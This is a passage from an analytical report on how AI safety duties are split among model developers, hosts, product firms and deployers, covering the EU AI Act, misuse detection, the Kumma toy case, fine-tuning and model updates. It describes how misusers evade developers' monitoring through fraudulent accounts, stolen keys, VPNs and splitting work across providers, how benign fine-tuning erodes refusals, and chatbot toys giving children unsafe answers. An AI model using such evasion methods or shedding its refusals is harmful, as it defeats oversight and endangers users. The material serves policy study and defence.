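| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documents for regulators, inform firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | All of the above, and also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and tampering | Same dates |
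| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, design it for human oversight, monitor it after sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, warn the provider of risks and serious incidents | Same dates as for the provider of the system |

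Much of the upper half of the table depends on how much computation was used to train the model. According to CMS, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it, and presumes systemic risk above 10^25. This systemic-risk threshold is a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the documents for regulators or downstream firms, unless the model has systemic risk.

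The Act requires the developer to give downstream firms enough information to understand well what the model can and can't do. The minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not include test results, which the developer must document for regulators. The note-taking firm could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misspells nebivolol.

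Less information has to go back up the supply chain. A clinic that deploys a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about serious incidents, but the Act doesn't generally require that provider to tell the model developer. As under the US state laws, a developer that must report serious incidents may therefore never hear about them.

### Parties who change roles

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with firms that change someone else's product. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026), a deployer can take on a provider's duties in three ways: putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or repurposing another system for a high-risk use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands.

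Suppose the Dutch clinic belongs to a hospital that starts using the scribe to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to manage the risks and document the testing of a product whose weights it has never seen.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised this idea when the Act was still a draft. They warned that customers would become responsible for training and testing they could not influence, while the company that controlled the technology would have no obligations. Customers might then only pretend to comply. The final Act addresses part of this criticism, because model developers now have duties of their own, and the original provider of a repurposed system must help the new one with information and technical access. But the original provider does not have to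 help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which the note-taking firm could do with one sentence in its terms.

A new ban on AI-generated sexual images matches each party's duties more closely to what it controls. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers images of children and realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, so an advertising agency is not liable under the ban merely because its supplier's filters are poor.

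The regulation lists possible safeguards at several layers, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and a way to report abuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the system and how the provider releases it, so a provider that has published the weights is expected to do less to correct misuse.

### How much to ask of firms that modify a model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model. According to CMS's summary, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the firm used more than a third as much computation as went into the original model.

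If the developer trained the original model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would become a provider only if it used more than 10^25, which very few firms could afford. A firm that used 9 × 10^24 operations would not become a provider, even though this is 90 times the amount at which the Commission presumes a new model to be general-purpose. If the note-taking firm used, say, 10^20 operations to adapt the model to medical speech, it would reach one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

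Modifiers often don't know how much computation the developer used. In that case, the guidelines let them use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. In the example, a modifier who couldn't find out the original figure would face a third of the limit that applies to one who could, so modifiers have a reason to press developers for the number.

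Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream firms. If the original developer trains its model further, the result counts as the same model, and the developer keeps its existing duties. A downstream firm that meets the test is responsible only for its modification. It might, for example, add a description of its new data and training methods to the original developer's documents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

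The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork about models they have barely changed, but it relies on computation, which is a poor measure of danger. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The main test mentions systemic risk and so might cover this, but the rule of thumb suggests that it would not. A modifier who then published the altered weights without building a product would probably have no duties as a provider under the Act.

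Other proposals would place more duties on downstream firms. Brown describes one from legal scholars, who would give the developers of generative models limited transparency duties and require companies that use those models in high-risk applications to manage the risks. European civil society groups objected in 2022 to shifting the obligations entirely downstream, arguing that this would make systems less safe because downstream firms lack the necessary skills and access. They accepted, however, that those firms were best placed to arrange human oversight, keep logs and test for a particular use.

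Brown also suggests that regulators could make the deployer responsible for confirming that the firms upstream had assessed their risks, or make the upstream firm supply only customers who agreed to assess theirs. Making the deployer check suits a regulator with no power over a foreign developer, but it would work badly for the clinic, which has little influence over its suppliers. An upstream firm has more influence over its customers, but this duty would give it another reason to inspect or refuse them.

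### Which parts are in force

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

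According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, sent these requests to developers on 24 August. Developers whose models have systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The note-taking firm could use it to reach a regulator with the power to question the model developer. This would partly make up for the weak flow of information upstream.

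Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. The code gives less legal protection than an official technical standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, explains that a company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission has not yet asked for a standard for general-purpose models.

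Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties further downstream, which apply to high-risk systems. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A scribe that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would fall under the 2028 date. A scribe that is not high-risk would have few duties under the Act even then. The stated reasons for the delay include missing technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

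Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the rules for high-risk systems demand too much, but the immediate problem for the division of duties is that Article 25 and the deployers' duties are postponed. As a result, a law designed to divide duties along the chain currently places most of its enforceable ones on the model developer.

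The Act also divides supervision. The AI Office generally supervises a product if the same company or corporate group made both the product and the model inside it. If the note-taking firm builds on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the scribe. A single fault could therefore require two regulators to compare what they know.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

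The main objection to dividing duties is that it leaves no one accountable. A patient with a complaint may face several organisations, each with a plausible reason to blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that every boundary between organisations gives the parties a chance to deflect blame, and that trade secrets and missing documents make the whole system harder to understand. One participant in the research compared this deflection to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure.

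There is some evidence that people inside these firms think this way. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners, who consistently acknowledged that harms occurred but nearly always saw them as somebody else's responsibility. Cloud customers who left their files open had made a similar assumption.

Supporters can reply that firms were dividing the work long before any law divided responsibility for it. Naming one responsible party would not give it the others' knowledge or control, and if lawmakers named the wrong one, the others would escape responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that including suppliers in the analysis need not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. Duties can overlap, so the note-taking firm's duty to check doses would not excuse the doctor from reading the note, although she may read it less carefully once she knows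 that the software checks the doses.

The patient also needs one obvious place to complain. Brown notes that the company offering the finished product will generally be legally liable, and can then examine whether its suppliers should pay some of the cost. That helps the patient, but a small firm that accepted a large supplier's standard terms may recover nothing from it. Brown also reports research suggesting that the most important measure is preserving a snapshot of the system at the time of the harm. For the nebivolol note, this would mean keeping the model version, the system prompt, the transcript, the draft and the signed note. No single party has all of these, so each would need a duty to keep its share and give it to an investigator.

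These measures answer much of the objection when somebody has failed to do an assigned job. They work less well when harm comes from how the parts interact. Suppose an update makes the model write drug names in a slightly different form, and the note-taking firm's dose-checking program no longer recognises them and skips the check without a warning. The updated model did better on the developer's tests, the program still works as the firm designed it, and the doctor is used to seeing an alert when a dose changes.

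If liability depends only on whether each party did its own job, a court might find nobody at fault. The law would also have to require one party to test the assembled product after every significant change. The note-taking firm is the natural choice, because it controls both the system prompt and the dose checker. But it can do this testing before patients are at risk only if the developer and the host warn it about updates and keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

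## Which layer can see enough to recognise harm

Assigning a duty is of little use if the party that holds it can't tell that anything is wrong. People who want controls in the application point out that the note-taking firm and the clinic know what the product is for. People who want duties on the model developer or the host reply that each customer sees only a small share of what a model does.

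The layers can recognise mostly different harms. A company that builds a product knows its purpose and setting, so it can catch errors that look normal in the text alone, such as a plausible but wrong dose. A toy company knows that its user may be four years old, so it can recognise that instructions for striking a match are dangerous, although they would be harmless in an app for campers. A host or model developer can compare requests from many customers, so it can recognise harms that appear only as a pattern. For example, a complaint about electricity prices is an ordinary opinion, but if one person requests several hundred, each meant to sound like a different American, they are probably propaganda.

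### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, a detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A host runs it on 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful. The detector catches 99 of those but also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

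Now suppose the host can pick out a group of requests in which 1 in 100 is harmful. Among 10,000 of these, the same detector again catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flags only about 10 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flags are right.

| Invented example: the same detector throughout | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
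| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 1% | About 50% | About 91% |

If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)). In the first column, a host that suspended a customer after every flag would be wrong about 99 times in 100. If its staff checked each flag first, they would read about 10,000 innocent messages, some containing patients' medical details, to find 99 harmful ones.

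The setting can raise *p*. A general detector for sexual content will produce many false alarms among novelists, doctors and couples, but nearly all of its alarms will be correct in a toy for small children.

An account's history can also raise *p*. If the detector's mistakes were independent, an honest customer who sends 100 requests would have less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of three or more false flags, so a host that investigated only repeated flags would bother far fewer honest people. But the mistakes are not really independent. A toxicologist who asks about poisons will set off the detector repeatedly, and her history will look much like a poisoner's. Her employer could explain her requests at once, but the host holds the history, so the two need to share information.

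### What model developers' own reports show

Model developers have found some patterns that no single customer could have noticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model, an average of roughly 670 each. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so the volume on one account would have proved little. Anthropic also had a strong reason to look, because it was the injured party.

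OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. One group posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI matched this material with posts on the social network X. The users had also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which discussed how to build believable accounts and avoid detection by social media companies. OpenAI could therefore read plans that people who saw only the posts on X could not.

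OpenAI still could not see everything. The users hid their location behind VPNs, services that route traffic through another country, and OpenAI could not establish exactly which institution the second group worked for. It found related accounts on X that spread a false story about leaked ChatGPT data, but none of them appeared to have posted text from its models, so it would not have found them from its own records. OpenAI does not say how it first noticed the two groups or how long they had been active. Both used ChatGPT, where OpenAI runs the application as well as the model. OpenAI would probably have known less about them if they had used another company's product built on its models.

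Criminals can also pose as a legitimate customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group of hackers who stole AI API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. The hackers used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. To a host, such requests appear to come from the key's owner. If the owner was checking the requests made with its key, it might have noticed that they had nothing to do with its business.

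Some of the best leads on misuse come from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began when WhatsApp alerted the company to a Cambodian group using ChatGPT for romance and investment scams. A messaging service can receive complaints from the people scammers contact, whereas a model developer usually cannot. Anthropic also relies on intelligence partners and public sources, which its *Threat Intelligence* lists alongside the company's own detection tools.

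Some attackers also divide their work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title describes a Chinese operator that used more than one model. Each developer would have seen only part of the work, and that part might have looked innocent.

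None of this shows how much misuse developers miss. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, which are not typical, and a company cannot list operations it never found. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well their monitoring worked. Developers have since published many more cases, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from successes alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that investigators can use a past attack as evidence of what an account was for, which makes misuse easier to recognise but comes too late for the first victims.

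### The teddy bear and its model

In late 2025 outsiders found harm in a product before the model developer publicly acted. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys with AI chatbots and tested the three that worked. One was FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. When the testers asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, though it advised asking an adult. It discussed sexual topics at length and introduced some that the testers had not mentioned.

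OpenAI had told PIRG that it gave its business customers tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). It is unclear whether OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the bear before then. The testers had no access to the model's weights or OpenAI's records, but they had the toy and knew that children would talk to it.

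Unlike the testers, OpenAI could cut off every Kumma bear at once, but only from its own models. PIRG had already found that the bear explained step by step how to light a match when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral. Within days after OpenAI suspended access, FoloToy's website listed a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance as the replacement.

FoloToy stopped selling its toys for a short safety review and then resumed. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that buyers could now select GPT-5.1 on FoloToy's web portal. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, and OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy might have advertised a model it did not have, opened an account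 under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but parents had no way to find out which.

Some model developers lack context about their customers' products partly because they do not ask for it. In March 2026, PIRG reported that its testers had signed up as developers with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, in less than 15 minutes each. A dishonest customer can lie on a form, but a toymaker that sells openly to families has little reason to.

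Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests a year later. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The improvement may have come from a newer model, better filters or both. Two other toys gave sexually explicit answers, one of them for the second year running. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, a weakness that a short test of the model would probably miss.

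Retailers could also spot warning signs in product listings without seeing any conversations. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed the toys were safe. They had found listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave the age range as 16 to 18.

### What hides users from the companies upstream

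When a cloud company resells a developer's model and hosts it, usually only the cloud company can build up an account's history. If an attacker opens one account with AWS, one with Microsoft and one with the developer, none of the three companies will have the attacker's whole history. The developer is the obvious company to combine the three accounts' histories, but it may have no right to see the two held by the cloud companies.

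Under an agreement not to retain data, a filter can still check each request as it arrives. But once the host deletes the text, an investigator can't compare today's requests with last week's. In the invented example, the host would lose much of the benefit of an account's history unless it kept a count of past flags. Even then, it couldn't reread the requests to see whether the flags were right. Customers often have good reasons for insisting on deletion. A hospital or law firm may have no right to let another company store what its patients or clients say.

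Developers can see even less when their models are used on classified networks. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example of the AI Giant Anthropic*, judges that Anthropic's ability to monitor Claude on classified American networks is "almost certainly extremely limited". This is an outside group's inference, but it fits what happened. Reports that the military had used Claude to plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reached the public through a leak to the press, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then grew. A developer can ban certain military uses in its contract and still have no practical way to check whether the customer complies.

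In ordinary commercial products, the host often can't tell one end user from another. To continue the invented example, suppose the note-taking firm has 2,000 doctors who each send 500 requests a month. Someone with one doctor's stolen login sends another 50 requests, all harmful. The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and about 50 correct ones, all of which appear to the host under the firm's name. If the firm labels each request with a user identifier, the host will see that most doctors have one alarm or none, while one has about 50. It can then block only that login.

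OpenAI recommends that firms send scrambled user identifiers to make this possible. But the host can then connect everything one doctor dictates, and the transcripts may reveal who she and her patients are. If the firm scrambles email addresses with a standard method, anyone who has a list of the doctors' addresses may be able to scramble them the same way and match the results. Random numbers that only the firm can connect to names are safer, but they still depend on the firm's honesty, because it could give a banned user a new number.

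Keeping data for a limited time also puts privacy at risk, since staff, thieves or a court may get at anything the host stores. Under the arrangement Anthropic is introducing for business customers, the customer stores the data and receives the warnings, which reduces this risk. This works much better when the customer is a clinic whose login has been stolen than when the customer is running the scam. Asking customers at sign-up what they are building doesn't expose any end user's words, so companies seem to have little reason to skip it.

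### Fairness when the use is unknown

Unfair treatment of a group can be harder to recognise than a wrong dose, because each answer may look normal on its own. For example, speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If an AI scribe had this fault, each patient would notice a few errors at most, and nobody would discover the difference without comparing groups.

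In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask what duties are feasible when fairness depends on context that upstream companies don't know. They divide companies into providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own work. In the clinic's chain, the model developer and the host would be providers, and the note-taking firm and the clinic would be deployers.

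Raman and colleagues doubt that a provider can remove bias before release. A model trained never to produce racist language may be useless to a researcher looking for old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Researchers also know too little about how bias in a general-purpose model carries over into finished products. Raman and colleagues would still expect providers to deal with blatant problems, such as a dataset in which every picture of a group is offensive. But they would not set a numerical target, such as requiring the selection rate for one group to be at least 80% of the rate for another.

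Instead, providers would disclose which companies they supply and for what kinds of use, and would pay for research into how their training choices affect later products. The disclosure matters because many employers may screen applicants with the same model. An applicant whom the model misjudges could be turned down by one employer after another, while each employer would see only its own rejection. An auditor who knew which employers shared the model could look for this pattern. Raman and colleagues accept that some of the information may be commercially sensitive, and suggest that it could go to regulators or certification bodies.

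Deployers would report which social groups their users belong to, how the product personalises its answers and what people use it for. They would also have both their own staff and outsiders test the product before and after release, using real and artificial data. Incident reports are not enough, because people often can't tell that a system is treating them worse than somebody else. But comparing groups means recording who belongs to each one, which may expose non-citizens or queer people to surveillance. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as little of this data as possible and restricting how people can access and analyse it.

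Most of these duties concern collecting and sharing information, so a company could fulfil them without changing an unfair product. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, but they think regulators cannot yet set sensible targets for a model whose uses are unknown. That reasoning is weaker for a finished product such as hiring software, because a regulator knows the use and could set a target for the results, whichever model the software runs on.

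### What developers tell everyone else

Developers publish little of the information such a scheme would need. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new questions and included new companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers were least open about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

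*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most companies that build agents publish little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. A firm that builds on a model may receive more information than the public does, but the minimum that EU law requires the model's provider to share with it does not include test results.

Families who buy AI toys usually learn even less. In the letter reported in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, 67 organisations and 42 individuals complained that companies do not make clear which models they use, how they tested the toys or what happens to children's data. PIRG's testers could not establish which models Curio's talking rocket used, although its privacy policy named OpenAI and Perplexity as companies that might receive a child's information. A parent who heard the rocket say something dangerous could complain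 to Curio, but would not know which model developer to warn.

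## Whether safeguards survive changes made at other layers

Test results help the note-taking firm only while they still apply to its product. The model developer, the host, the firm itself and the clinic can each change their part later without asking the others. A safeguard that worked in the developer's test may fail in the clinic as a result, even though nobody meant to remove it.

### Instructions that other firms cannot see

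Several organisations can add instructions to the same product. The model developer may write some general ones, the note-taking firm adds its own, and a hospital group might add a few lines about its patients. Each usually sees only the part it wrote, and the doctor sees none of it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an addition can change how a model treats groups of people.

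The study tested six commercial models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 50 descriptions of people by race, religion, politics, union membership, health, or sex and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt described the user, for example as a socialist. In another, the user gave that description in their own message. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the groups, and a separate program scored every text for negative tone from 0 to 1.

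For each group, Neumann and colleagues calculated the range between the highest and lowest scores across audiences, then averaged the ranges. A high average means that a model's tone varies widely with the stated audience. For five of the six models, the average was higher when the system prompt identified the audience than when the user did. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.127 for GPT-4o and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output accused centrists of preserving economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user gave the same information.

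A second experiment used 40 scenarios in which models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ. The user's identity had no bearing on the cases, so the rankings should have stayed the same. Stating the identity outright in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black.

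The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. Some of the difference may come from that extra instruction rather than from where the identity was stated. This hardly matters to a firm further along the chain, since in either case text it can't see has changed the output.

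Neumann and colleagues argue that an organisation that notices a bias can't tell whether it comes from its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination. They did not test several layers of hidden instructions together, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They want auditors to examine system prompts along with training data and outputs. For the note-taking firm, this would mean testing the product with both its own prompt and the hospital group's lines.

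### What fine-tuning does to trained refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can weaken its refusals even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. A firm that fine-tunes a model only to understand medical notes may end up with one that answers requests the original refused.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on ordinary material changed refusal rates in four open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned in up to five fields, which produced 16 altered versions. Across seven sets of mostly harmful requests, 15 of the 16 had a lower average refusal rate than before fine-tuning.

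| Material used for fine-tuning | Models tested | Change in average refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 |
| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Computer code | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |

The damage is hard to predict. In the results for code, one model hardly changed, while another's refusal rate fell from 78% to 14%. The results also depend on the test. One of the medical models refused about 80% of the requests in one set and 22% in another, so a firm that used only the first set might have thought the model was fine. Each figure comes from a single run on a fairly small model, and the largest models may behave differently.

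Seth and colleagues also describe two more realistic cases. They fine-tuned a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. It did as well as before on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate on one standard test fell by 29.5 points from 87%. The other case was an assistant for loan decisions, and a general safety test would have missed most of the change in its behavior. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four points, but its refusal rate on prompts that tried to make it break fair-lending rules fell from 8% to zero. After fine-tuning, 96% of its answers justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 67%.

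Other studies of medical models report similar results, though not consistently. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used test conversations in Japanese to compare two medical models with the general models they came from. The smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety, down from 5.60 for its general model, and the larger scored 4.85, down from 6.40. The best commercial models scored above 9 on the same scale.

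*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 risky medical questions. A general version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, did so for 61.2%, and another medical version for 4.8%. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models for controlling care robots, UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while several other medical models became less safe. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a model's safety from the word "medical" in its name, or from one good result on a different task.

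The firm that fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to find the problem, because it has the altered model and the original developer may never see it. The firm can often repair the damage too. In the four cases that Seth and colleagues compare in detail, at least one repair raised the refusal rate above that of the original model, although a model that refuses more may also refuse harmless requests.

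Many firms use a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may download such models from public collections without repeating the original safety training, and often without knowing exactly what the supplier did. The supplier would usually fall below the EU's one-third threshold, a gap that Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls a regulatory blind spot. Gomes adds that closed models have the same problem, since companies sell fine-tuning of those too. The host of a closed model still runs the altered version, however, so it could test that version again before putting it into service.

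### Safeguards that may last longer

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to survive later fine-tuning better than training a model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' performance on questions related to biological threats. The models also resisted deliberate attempts to restore it with up to 10,000 training steps, more than earlier studies had tried.

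*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies data filtering to protein models instead of text models. Models trained without viral proteins did worse on viral proteins but no worse on others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. The paper calls filtering the most durable safeguard so far and says undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing later safety training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the durability in *Deep Ignorance* came from a technical choice in how the researchers represented the model.

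Even if filtering lasts, it affects only what the model has learned. An application developer can connect a filtered model to a search tool, which lets it read material that the model developer left out of the training data. Control over dangerous knowledge would then depend partly on the search tool, which the model developer may not have chosen.

A limit on closed models is also less effective once an open-weight model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends partly on the date, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came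 out a month earlier.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the real gap longer.

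These figures measure general ability, and an open-weight model's lag could be longer or shorter on a particular dangerous task. Still, they suggest that a model developer who withholds an ability often delays its wider availability by months rather than years. The delay achieves much more if defenders use the time, for example to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

### When the model changes underneath the product

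A product built on a rented model can start behaving differently even if the firm that built it changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines how this affects fairness audits. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias, and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. Relying on an earlier audit makes sense only if the tool has stayed much the same.

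Facchini used models from five companies to screen start-ups for investment. Each model read a pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to suggest a different gender, origin or level of prestige. Each run covered 216 combinations, 25 times each. The runs took place on three dates between September 2025 and October 2026 and totalled 248,400 requests.

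Founders from elite universities got more money on average in all 16 runs of the main pitch, but of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Their makers had retired two of the others, and the host had withdrawn the third from the service the study used. The extra amount GPT-4.1 gave elite founders had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an earlier advantage for French names had disappeared. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. The 2025 responses have no record of which model produced them, and Facchini can't say what caused the change.

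The replacement models differed more. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

Facchini also read the suppliers' contracts and documentation. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or set a notice period for changes. The notice periods were in documentation that the suppliers could edit at any time.

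| Supplier | Minimum notice in its documentation | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice of shutdown |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from the shared service in May 2026 |
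| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 3.7 Flash: requests redirected to version 3.8 from October 2026 |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either applied. Changes that leave the weights alone can also matter. Anthropic promises that a fixed version of a model will stay the same, but the promise does not cover the model's safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. In July 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. A change like this could start removing parts of a clinic's notes overnight.

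The firm or clinic must therefore show that its system is fair or safe, while the model developer and host control when the evidence goes out of date. Facchini proposes that suppliers give binding notice, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which version produced it. Firms that use the models should keep those records and repeat the audit when a version changes, instead of waiting until year-end. The EU's AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, but as Facchini reads the Act, it sets no notice period for changes to the model inside.

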